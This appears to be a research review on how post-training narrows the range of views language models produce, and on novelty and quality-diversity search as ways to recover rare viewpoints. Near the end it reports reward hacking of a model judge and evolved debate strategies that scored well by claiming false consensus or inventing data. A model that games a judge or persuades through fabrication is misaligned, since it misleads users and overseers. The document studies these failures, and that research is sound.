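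1. It gives every response a target share proportional to e^(R/α), where α controls how evenly the shares spread.
2. It calculates the policy's current shares from the average log-probability per token, so that long responses are not at a disadvantage.
3. It adds the average squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss.

Squared error was chosen over forward KL because the gradient of forward KL can grow without limit when the policy gives a response almost no probability.

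α worked best between 0.8 and 1.2. With α = 1, two responses whose rewards differ by 0.3 get target shares of about 57 and 43 percent, and responses with equal rewards get equal shares. DMPO therefore changes both the target and how the policy approaches it. Li and colleagues say that ordinary GRPO corresponds to α near zero, where the target is a spike on the best response. Minimizing a forward divergence to that target would also produce a spike, so their results do not show that the direction of the divergence was the problem.

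On text versions of hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes between cities, DMPO's solutions were on average 43.9 percent as good as a reference solver's, compared with 40.1 percent for GRPO's. On visual versions, DMPO scored 43.1 percent and GRPO 38.4, but the matching term without GRPO reached only 38.5. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5 to 44.5 percent. These scores measure how good the solutions are, not how many different ones the model finds. The policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, was lower than with GRPO, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign of confident, structured reasoning. DMPO may have improved the search for good solutions, but these results are weak evidence that it preserved variety. It also can't reinforce a view that never appears in a sampled group.

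GRPO weakens the effect of rewarding responses for differing from the rest of their group, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. If two good responses differ, both earn the diversity bonus. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, which includes the same bonus, so in a group of two the bonus cancels out. Groups of four keep a third of the intended weight, and groups of eight keep three sevenths.

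Gao and colleagues tested this with a nine-billion-parameter model on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the share of people who chose each answer. They rewarded the model for matching those shares, which is a form of distributional pluralism. Before training, the model's squared error was 0.20. Training it using GRPO with groups of two made it collapse onto the majority answer and raised the error to 0.49. A corrected version of GRPO, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08. OP-GRPO does not have this flaw, because its uniqueness term doesn't depend on the rest of the group.

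### Strategy collapse

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study how training concentrates on a few methods of solving a problem. They count two responses as using the same strategy if reinforcing one also makes the other more probable, and if updates from other responses affect both similarly. On mathematics problems, the groups formed this way roughly matched the solution methods that a language model identified.

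Huang and colleagues' first theorem covers GRPO and two related algorithms. If responses are long, the learning rate is very small and accuracy stays above zero and below 100 percent, one strategy for a given question very likely ends up with almost all the probability. Their second theorem states that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate across many questions, provided that different questions rarely share an answer. They argue that this conflict between concentrating on one strategy and needing several explains why accuracy on mathematics problems improved and then suddenly fell under five training recipes, one of which included a KL penalty.

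A third theorem shows why the penalty may fail. If the gap in reward between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one. This follows from the exponential formula. Because the theorem requires a difference in reward, it does not predict collapse among strategies that score equally.

Mesh Learning counters this concentration by having another language model write several solution methods for each question before training. The model being trained practises all of them, and an extra term in the objective keeps any one from dominating. Accuracy rose by up to 13.4 percentage points over the baselines on Qwen models and up to 11.5 on Phi models. For contested questions, the equivalent would be to practise a prepared list of viewpoints, which would not protect any view missing from the list.

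### When one response contains several views

All these results concern the probabilities of whole responses or strategies. A model can therefore concentrate on one response and still satisfy Overton pluralism, as long as that response is comprehensive. But asking the model again will no longer bring up views that used to appear only in some responses.

The optimum also gives an exact rule for a single view within longer responses. To get its final odds of appearing, multiply its starting odds by

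average of e^(R/β) over responses with the view / average of e^(R/β) over responses without it

Both averages are over the starting model's responses. An unlisted view receives no reward itself, so whether training makes it more or less common depends on the listed views that appear with it.

Suppose half of the responses without the religious objection match four listed views, as do a quarter of those with it, and all the others match three. With β = 0.1, the odds that a response mentions the objection fall by 45 percent. Even as β approaches zero, they fall only by half, because some responses with the objection still earn the top score. If no response with the objection matched four listed views, the odds would fall by about 90 percent with β = 0.1, and to zero as β approached zero. Concentration therefore eliminates an unlisted view only if no top-scoring response includes it.

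The space available in a response therefore matters as much as the penalty. OP-GRPO caps responses at 8,000 tokens and has no separate length penalty, so a policy can usually add the objection without dropping a listed view. The stepped coverage reward makes it easier still to add the objection.

The drift that Sinha and colleagues describe could still put the objection at a disadvantage. A language model writes one token at a time and does not have a separate score for each complete response. Suppose it has written four listed views and can either stop or add the objection. If those were its only options, equal rewards would favor neither on average. But it can also repeat a view and lose reward. As training makes repetition less likely, the more common of the two good options gains on the other, as A did on B. If the objection is rare, stopping is the more common option and gains on adding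 the objection.

How much this matters in a real model is unknown, because none of these experiments rewarded covering several views in one response. Researchers could find out by saving copies of a model at intervals during OP-GRPO training and counting how often each copy mentions particular unlisted views in responses with equal coverage. At the optimum, each view's share of those responses would stay constant, whereas drift would make views that were rare at the start even rarer.

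## How much variety do language models lose, and at which stage?

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models to summarise text, some only by imitating sample summaries and others also by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning reduced variety in both wording and meaning, according to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025). In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured variety after every stage of training and found that most of the loss came earlier, when models imitated sample answers.

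### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data and saved copies of the models from each stage. They tested 13 copies with seven billion parameters, namely the pretrained model and three lines of training that grew out of it:

- The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before answering. It begins by imitating about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
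- The Instruct line answers directly. It imitates about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models.
- The RL-Zero line skips imitation and applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. Its six versions have different rewards or lengths of training.

The Think and Instruct lines both go through three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates sample answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty.

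The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Most tasks had 500 prompts. They measured variety in four ways: distinct word sequences, mean distance between embeddings, contradictions and the Vendi score. The table shows how each stage changed the mean distance, as a percentage of the pretrained model's distance:

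| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line, which shows a 38 percent loss, starts from the Think model that had already lost 62 percent, rather than from the pretrained model, so its own fine-tuning brought some variety back. Karouzos and colleagues credit the wider range of sources, but note that retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own. The two lines differ in their data, number of teachers and starting points, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

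The researchers also tested whether written reasoning caused the loss of variety, by making the Think models answer without it. They report that this didn't restore variety. Their figures support this for contested questions, where the mean distance went from 0.091 to 0.102. On three summarisation tasks, however, the distance roughly doubled, although the summaries also got worse.

Variety in wording and variety in meaning often moved in opposite directions. For stories, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the pretrained model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Think model apparently told similar stories in more varied words. Part of the rise in the word score may just reflect the pretrained model repeating itself within single answers, which lowers its score because the score pools all 16 answers.

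### Contested questions

For contested questions, the study used prompts from PRISM, the dataset that also supplied most of OvertonBench's questions. The loss there was larger than average:

| Model | Mean distance | Vendi score (maximum 16) | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.408 | 4.6 | 1.09 |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 0.100 | 1.7 | 1.04 |
| Think, final | 0.091 | 1.6 | 1.04 |
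| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 0.141 | 2.0 | 0.93 |
| Instruct, final | 0.090 | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| RL-Zero (range over six models) | 0.367–0.400 | 4.2–4.6 | 1.06–1.09 |

The mean distance fell by 78 percent in both the Think and Instruct lines. Sixteen answers from either final model had about as much variety as 1.6 unrelated answers, as measured by Vendi score.

Contradictions changed much less. A score above 1 means that the answers contradict one another more than they imply one another, and the final Think model stayed slightly above 1. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether its answers took different positions or were simply inconsistent. The method also compares the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on, so two answers that make the same points in a different order can look more different than they are.

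Some of the lost variety had no value to users. A language model judge preferred the final Think model's answers to the pretrained model's in 94 percent of comparisons on PRISM. The RL-Zero models, which kept nearly all of the pretrained model's variety, won only 52 to 63 percent of their comparisons against it.

### Losing wrong answers and narrowing the right ones

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate two kinds of loss. A model that stops making mistakes loses the variety of its mistakes, which is an improvement. A model that also stops using some of its correct solutions has narrowed in a way that may matter. To tell them apart, the researchers measured the mean distance twice, over all 16 answers and over the correct ones alone. The share of the loss due to narrowing is then roughly

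fall in distance among correct answers / fall in distance among all answers

The table applies this formula to the published distances for the pretrained and final Instruct models:

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share due to narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
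| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat different shares in their text, most noticeably 38 percent for MBPP, so only the broad pattern is reliable. Also, the second measurement includes a prompt only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. The pretrained model rarely did so on HumanEval, so its correct answers come from fewer and probably easier problems than the Instruct model's.

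Even so, the split settles part of the dispute over whether collapse is harmful or just quality control. Collapse is mostly quality control on HumanEval and mostly narrowing on IFEval.

Opinions have no answer key, so making the same split for PRISM requires first deciding which answers are valid. Suppose a pretrained model answers the question about compulsory voting 16 times. Ten answers argue for views on the earlier list of five, two give the religious objection, and four are unrelated text. After training, all 16 argue for listed views. Losing the four unrelated answers is quality control, while losing the religious objection is narrowing. A researcher who judged validity by the list, which omits the religious objection, would count all six lost answers as quality control and miss the narrowing.

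### More good answers from the same number of samples

Shypula and colleagues argue that users care about the number of different *good* answers they get, and that training can raise it. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which described an input but left open what to do with it, and sampled 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran on the test inputs without error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs. The score, which they call effective semantic diversity, is

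different valid programs / all programs sampled

If 10 of a pretrained model's 32 programs run, and 8 of those do different things, it scores 8/32, or 25 percent. If 30 of a trained model's 32 programs run, and 15 of those do different things, it scores 15/32, or 47 percent, even though half of the programs that run are repeats.

In the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, models trained on preferences scored higher than those trained only to imitate sample answers, and both scored higher than pretrained models. The preference-trained models repeated themselves more when the researchers compared only valid programs, pair by pair, but they produced enough additional valid programs to more than make up for the repetition. A test with 100 story prompts also favoured preference training, although it relied on a language model to judge both quality and similarity.

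This agrees with the Olmo 3 results more than it first seems to, because both studies found narrowing among good answers, though they counted different things. If pretrained models often answer questions about voting with irrelevant text, a trained model could produce a larger number of defensible views in 16 attempts even as its defensible answers grew more alike. But the validity test for programs was easy to pass, and "runs without error" has no obvious equivalent for an argument.

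### Is reinforcement learning the main cause?

In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning changed the average variety of the Think and Instruct lines by five percentage points or less, and it left the RL-Zero models with 93 percent of the variety they started with. The theory of how rewards concentrate probability may still be right, since it describes training that reaches the optimum, and these runs may have stopped well short of it. Most RL-Zero models had not learned much. They solved 50 to 61 percent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the pretrained model and 93 percent for the final Think model.

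Reinforcement learning also reduced variety more in some cases than the averages suggest. On GSM8K, it removed 37 percentage points of variety from the Instruct line. The version of RL-Zero trained longest on code raised its success on HumanEval from 1.6 to 66.5 percent, and the mean distance across all its programs rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439. Among correct programs alone, however, the distance was 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the pretrained model. The correct programs were more alike, but the overall mean didn't show this because it included the varied failures.

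A controlled experiment suggests that the loss of variety is not specific to one training method. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side on questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflected opposite cultural values, such as individual choice and loyalty to the group. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning all made the favoured side dominant, including on topics left out of the training. Supervised fine-tuning did so on nearly all the test questions within a small fraction of its first pass through the data.

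The models also became worse at giving the other side when explicitly asked for it. In most failures, a model could no longer recognise which of two answers expressed the requested view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability with little change to the default answer. The ability lasted longer when models answered in their own words instead of choosing between options, but it eventually declined there too.

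Dierking and colleagues show that imitation alone, without any reward, can remove a reasonable view from a model's answers. They made their training one-sided on purpose, so their results don't predict how much variety an ordinary model will lose. The results also can't be used to rank the methods, because fine-tuning was the only one they tried on all three models.

This matters for OP-GRPO, which also begins with imitation and uses responses written by a single model. If an unlisted view became rare during imitation, the KL penalty would then have helped to keep it rare. Comparing the models before imitation, after imitation and after reinforcement learning would show which stage removed the view.

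### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching models helps a user who tires of one model's answers less than one might hope. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times.

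The average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same sentence word for word when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When the researchers pooled the 25 models' answers to each request, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models on average.

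The study compares finished models, so it can't show at which stage they became alike. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the cause is pretraining data, later training or the use of some models' output to train others.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated part of the study with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked for metaphors on 12 topics and found that answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result. They dispute what this number means, because any two answers to one request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. The number looks extreme next to the original study's random pairs, which had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs were answers to different requests.

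Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between original answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61 percent of all pairs for the same request exceeded 0.8. So the answers do repeat ideas, but much of their similarity comes from answering the same question. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs only as a guide to the scale.

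Counting ideas directly shows the variety more clearly. A language model identified what time was compared to in all 750 of the newer models' metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them. Other comparisons included sculptors, pickpockets, weavers, fires and glaciers, and many of these came from the 132 answers that offered several metaphors. Five of the models produced most of those answers. Of the 37 comparisons found, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several. Much of the variety therefore lay within single answers, where a measure of the distance between answers can easily miss it.

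Neither study collected a usable set of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to in a small pilot, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, so a crowd of human writers might also favour that metaphor. The creative tasks discussed earlier did include human samples, and the models covered far fewer kinds of response than people did.

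The newer models could also be prompted to use the river and its equivalents less often. The most effective rewordings, such as a request to write as a poet who avoids clichés, reduced the most common idea from 48 to about 34 percent of the answers that could be classified. But the number of different ideas did not reliably rise, so rewording seems to have spread the answers more evenly over ideas the models already produced.

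### What a single answer can gather

Lake and colleagues tested whether training a model for chat makes it combine in one answer what it previously spread over several. For each of 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice, they took one answer from Llama 2's chat version and five from the pretrained model. GPT-4 rated how helpful each pretrained answer was and how much of it the chat answer contained. Pretrained answers that contained something the chat answer lacked were usually unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly contained the same material as the chat answer.

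In a second test, GPT-4 sorted answers to the 434 controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The earlier finding that the chat version tended to present both sides comes from this test. The chat version's answers to the same question also fell into the same category more often.

"Both" is a low standard for Overton pluralism. An answer that gives one argument for compulsory voting and one against it counts as "both", as does an answer with six distinct views. The test of missing content depends on what GPT-4 rates as helpful. GPT-4 might rate an answer that argues only from a minority's religious beliefs as unhelpful to most people who ask about voting, and the test would then count its absence as a small loss. Five samples are also too few to catch rare views. If a pretrained model gives the religious objection in 2 percent of its answers, five samples will miss it about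 90 percent of the time.

Lake and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They studied two English datasets and models of up to seven billion parameters, and they warn against assuming that models will handle diverse viewpoints well elsewhere. A comparison that begins with the pretrained model's answers also can't detect views that the model never produces.

The fall in variety on PRISM could therefore mean that a trained model gives the same broad survey of views every time, or that it gives the same one-sided case every time. The Olmo 3 measurements can't distinguish the two. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that a model could look collapsed and still preserve the positions that matter most. Since the saved copies of Olmo 3 are public, researchers could find out which is happening by counting the views inside each answer at every stage. They could use the 45 PRISM questions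 already in OvertonBench, which come with opinions from American participants to compare against.

Narrowing across samples limits what training can reinforce, whatever a single answer contains, because GRPO can favour a view only if some of the sampled answers express it. If one answer in ten mentions the religious objection, a group of eight will include it at least once 57 percent of the time. If earlier training has cut that rate to one in fifty, the chance falls to 15 percent. In the other 85 percent of groups, even a reward for mentioning the objection would have nothing to reinforce.

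## How does novelty search work, and could it search for viewpoints?

A developer who wants training to reinforce rare views may first need a way to find them. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes novelty search, an algorithm for finding what a search aimed at a goal can miss. It comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly copies some of them with random changes. Such programs usually copy the candidates that come closest to a goal, but novelty search copies those that behave least like anything it has produced so far, regardless of the goal.

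Each round has five steps:

1. The program runs every candidate and describes its behaviour as a list of numbers.
2. It finds the candidate's *k* nearest neighbours, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared.
3. It averages the distances to those neighbours to get a novelty score.
4. It adds the candidate to the archive if the score is above a threshold.
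5. It copies the highest-scoring candidates, with random changes, to make the next population.

In symbols, if μ₁, …, μₖ are the nearest neighbours of candidate *x*, then

novelty(x) = (1/*k*) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Suppose the candidates are robots in a maze, and the program describes each one by the point where it stops. The goal is at (10, 8), just behind a wall. Earlier robots stopped at (7, 8), (8, 9), (9, 8) and (2, 3). A new robot, A, stops at (8, 8), two units from the goal, and another, B, stops at (2, 8), eight units away. With *k* = 2, A's two nearest neighbours are one unit away, so its novelty is 1. B's two nearest neighbours are five units away, so its novelty is 5. Novelty search therefore copies B, although a search for the goal would copy A.

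### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots, each with a small neural network that turned sensor readings into movement. They used two mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. In the harder one, a robot has to move well away from the goal before it can reach it. They ran each method 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run, and counted the runs that produced a robot able to reach the goal:

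| Robots copied | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Those that stopped nearest the goal | 40 | 3 |
| The most novel | 40 | 39 |
| Chosen at random | 21 | 4 |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for ending near the goal worked no better than choosing robots at random. Robots stuck in a dead end near the goal scored well, so the search kept copying them. A robot that completed the first part of the correct route scored worse because that part leads away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate results stepping stones. In novelty search, the first robot to get that far scores well because it ends up somewhere new, while robots that stop in a dead end no longer score well once several others have stopped there.

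Arguments may also have stepping stones. A clumsy appeal to scripture might not match any view on a list about compulsory voting, but a model could develop it into a clear statement of the religious objection.

The results also depended on how the program described behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only which of 16 large squares a robot stopped in, novelty search still solved the hard maze but needed about three times as many robots. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. The large squares group places that are close together, but distance from the goal groups places on opposite sides of the maze, so the search can no longer distinguish dead ends from places that lead towards the goal.

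### Why most new behaviour is useless in a large space

The maze's outer walls enclose the robots, so they soon run out of easy ways to stop somewhere new. Lehman and Stanley removed two of these walls, which let robots wander into the empty space outside, and ran each method 100 times. A robot could now score as novel by leaving the maze in a slightly different direction from the others, without learning anything about it. Novelty search succeeded five times and the search for the goal succeeded twice, a difference that could easily be chance.

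Written arguments resemble the maze without walls, because a model can keep producing new ones without getting closer to a view that anyone holds. After the argument about paper, it could offer one about the pencils, then one about the floors of polling stations.

One fix is to set a minimum standard. In minimal-criteria novelty search, a 2010 variant by the same two researchers, a candidate that fails a basic test gets no reward for novelty. A test that disqualified robots for leaving the maze could replace the missing walls. For arguments, the test could be whether the conclusion follows from the premises, which would exclude the argument from paper. The method then depends on how well the test separates strange but serious views from nonsense.

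A second repair makes similar candidates compete on quality. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites, which divides the space of behaviours into a grid and keeps the best candidate it has found for each cell. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses the algorithm to evolve training problems for language models, gives its steps:

1. Pick a candidate from the grid at random and change it.
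2. Use the new candidate's description to find its cell.
3. Score its quality.
4. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant.

MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity algorithm, which looks for a varied set of good candidates instead of a single best one. It sorts candidates by their traits into the cells of a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. A candidate never has to beat those in other cells, so an unusual one can survive while the search improves it. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) tested this protection by using a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. Replacing the grid with a single cell made the search significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

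### Quality-diversity search for opinions

A robot's final position is easy to record, but a program can't directly measure what opinion a text expresses. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used a language model to judge this. One task was to write varied opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based foods. The grid was a single row of 20 cells, running from negative to positive opinions.

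The search began with three handwritten examples, one negative, one neutral and one positive. At each step, a language model took a few texts from the grid as examples and wrote a similar one. Another model was then asked whether the new text was a high-quality text on the topic, and the probability of "yes" relative to "no" became its quality score. The model was also asked whether the opinion was positive or negative, and the relative probability of those answers determined the text's cell. After 2,000 steps, the researchers added up the best quality score in each cell.

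By this measure, the method clearly beat four simpler ones on opinions and on short stories. The models are now several generations old, but the human evaluation is still informative because people saw much less difference. Six annotators, drawn from the research team and their colleagues, rated texts without knowing which method had produced them. They gave each text a quality rating and assigned it to one of three categories, such as positive, negative or neutral. The table averages the results for opinions and two story tasks:

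| Method | Human score for quality and variety | Human quality rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Repeated sampling from one fixed prompt | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Search for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.53 |

Sampling from the fixed prompt, which contained the three handwritten examples, did about as well as the full search. The study had only 15 texts per method, too few to show or rule out a small difference. It also used only three categories, so it couldn't reward the finer variety that a 20-cell grid is meant to provide.

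The model was fairly good at categorizing texts. Its category matched a given annotator's 73 percent of the time, as often as two annotators matched each other. Its quality scores were less reliable, rising with human ratings over most of the range but not among texts that scored above 0.995. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking through phrasings that the model scores highly but people don't.

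They also tested novelty search on the same tasks, with and without a minimum standard of quality. Quality-diversity search scored higher than both versions. The minimum standard tended to help only on the hardest task, where stories varied in both genre and ending.

None of these measures shows whether the texts give different reasons. Texts that praised or dismissed vegetables only for their effects on health, with 20 degrees of enthusiasm, could fill the whole row. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to specify which kinds of variety to look for and that the search leaves out the rest. When they asked for stories that varied in whether the spy or the politician was the hero, the two characters barely interacted in many of the results.

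### Searching for varied people

*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) searches for variety among simulated people. A language model turns a short description of a subject into a questionnaire with two or three scales. A program writes descriptions of 25 people, and another model answers the questionnaire as each of them. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite code, then revises the program to spread the answers more widely over the scales. On questionnaires not used in the search, the best program covered 82 percent of the space of possible answers. A set of personas based on US demographic statistics covered 73 percent, and a program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for the same purpose covered 65 percent.

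Spreading answers out could produce personas unlike any real person. To check, Paglieri and colleagues gave a standard personality test to 100 personas from each method and compared their results with those of 1,000 real people. The search had not used the human data.

| Source of personas | Within the human range | Share of human range covered |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 98.0% | 62.9% |
| Claude's program | 100% | 54.1% |
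| Personas based on US statistics | 100% | 51.5% |

The evolved program reached more kinds of people, and only two of its 100 personas fell outside the human range. This is encouraging, because the search rewarded spread without checking whether real people give such answers. But every answer on the questionnaire is a number from 1 to 5, so a persona can't earn novelty with an absurd argument. And the comparison with humans covered only personality traits, not political opinions.

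The scales can also hide the reasons behind a view, just as grouping people by their votes can. A religious objector and a libertarian would count as different only if the model that wrote the questionnaire had included a scale that separated them.

### Searching for reasons

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) comes closer to a search for new reasons. It addresses decisions, such as which company Walt Disney should buy, where the options are fixed but the reasons for choosing them are not. Each candidate pairs an option with a written reason.

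The program keeps an archive of recommendations instead of filling a grid. It first picks a company, favouring ones that look promising or differ from those already in the archive. A language model is given three archived recommendations and writes a reason for the new choice by adapting one of them, combining several or trying something they lack. An embedding model then finds the new recommendation's three nearest neighbours in the archive, and a second language model judges whether it is novel compared with them. If it is, it enters the archive. If not, it enters only if it beats its nearest neighbour in a blind comparison, and it then replaces that neighbour.

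For Disney, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the reasons, the archive held 214 recommendations after 1,000 attempts. A simpler version that chose companies at random and showed the model no earlier recommendations kept 85. Across all the tasks and two writing models, showing earlier recommendations enlarged the archive in 14 of 16 comparisons, which suggests that old reasons can lead to new ones.

However, GPT-5.6 gave the 214 Disney recommendations an average quality score of only 2.9 out of 10, and the simpler version's recommendations averaged 2.4. Most companies are probably poor purchases for Disney whatever the reason for buying them, but the admission rule contributes to the problem because it admits novel candidates without testing their quality, and it would admit the argument from paper in the same way.

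The experiments also provide little evidence on whether the method can find several reasons for one choice. The bonus for variety depends on the company, not the reason, and it falls to zero once the company is in the archive. As a result, no final archive contained the same company twice. In a search for views on voting, the stance would correspond to the company and the argument to the reason. The developer would need many arguments for each of a few stances, but this version of the method avoids repeating a stance. Basing the bonus on the reason instead would be a natural change, but Ishida and colleagues did not test it.

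### Can a model judge what is interestingly new?

*OMNI* (2023) popularised asking a language model whether something is interesting. It used the model's answers to choose what an AI agent should practise when the number of possible tasks is unlimited. Many tasks are new and learnable but pointless, and a formula for novelty can't be used to separate them from worthwhile ones. A model trained on human writing may have learned something about what people find worthwhile. Agents that practised tasks chosen this way did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or only by how fast the agents were learning.

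*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) checked such judgements against the choices of mathematicians. The study used theorems from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, and recorded which ones people had selected by marking them as main results, putting them on lists of important theorems or naming them. A language model rated how significant each theorem would seem to mathematicians. When it saw only the statements, it ranked a selected theorem above an unselected one in 76 to 81 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. A simple statistical model based on features such as proof length and the range of subjects the proof drew on did slightly better, at 78 to 83 percent.

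When the language model could also read the proofs, it matched the statistical model on main results and named theorems and beat it on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach and survey. That knowledge helps predict what a community already values. In a search for unlisted views, it could bias the model against a small religious community whose arguments rarely appear in textbooks or newspapers.

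Judgements of novelty are also unstable. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models on research ideas from a machine learning conference. They selected papers whose reviewers agreed about the work's originality and added ideas written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one format, the model had to choose the more novel of two ideas. Telling it that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could reverse its choice on more than half of the pairs and change its accuracy by over 50 percentage points.

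The effect of a given wording also varied between models. In another format, judges rated one idea at a time, and the usual instructions warned them not to credit trivial contributions. On the set that included model-written ideas, removing the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 12.7 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 8.2. Letting judges read related papers or reason for longer helped little. These models are older than the judge in *QD-Rec*, so the size of the effect may have changed. But anyone running a search that relies on such a judge should at least repeat the judge's decisions with several wordings before treating the archive as a record of new views.

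A judge of quality needs similar care, because the search will keep whatever the judge favours. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolved debate strategies and rated them by how often they won over a model acting as judge. In one example, falsely claiming that everyone supports something was rated 479, close to the best in its group, while inventing data was rated 332. A strategy from the fifth generation, rated 567, told the debater to begin by establishing its credentials and "unparalleled expertise". A search for varied persuasive arguments can therefore favour dishonest ones.

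### Which differences count

Suppose that a developer describes arguments about compulsory voting as Bradley and colleagues described opinions about vegetables, on one scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for), and divides it into 20 equal cells. The archive starts with the five listed views. The freedom to abstain is at 0.04, uninformed votes at 0.06, fines on the poor at 0.12, legitimacy at 0.93 and civic duty at 0.97. A judge rates the freedom to abstain 8 out of 10 for quality. Two new arguments arrive, and the table gives their novelty with *k* = 2:

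| New argument | Position | Quality | Novelty | Result in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious objection | 0.03 | 7 | 0.02 | Loses to the freedom to abstain |
| Argument from paper | 0.81 | 1 | 0.14 | Fills an empty cell |

Novelty search scores the argument from paper seven times as high as the religious objection. MAP-Elites discards the objection despite its high quality, because a better argument already occupies its cell, and keeps the argument from paper because its cell is otherwise empty. Both methods work as intended, but the scale measures only which side an argument takes and how strongly, so it can't register a new reason for the same side. Describing arguments this way repeats the mistake of describing robots by their distance from the goal.

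Adding a second scale for the grounds of an argument would help. With three stances (for, against and mixed) and five grounds (liberty, fairness, legitimacy, duty and religion), the grid has 15 cells, including one for the religious objection. The developer writes only eight labels, but the search may also find views they never thought of, such as a religious argument in favour of compulsory voting. This is an advantage over a reference set, where someone has to write down every view in advance.

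But the labels are also a fixed list. If the developer leaves out religion, the judge has to put the religious objection under another label, probably liberty, where it would again lose to the argument about the freedom to abstain. A cell for "other" would keep it only until a better argument on some unrelated ground replaced it. Bradley and colleagues used a similar fixed list for poems. They asked GPT-4 which of five genres each poem was closest to, so a poem in free verse had to count as a haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick or hymn.

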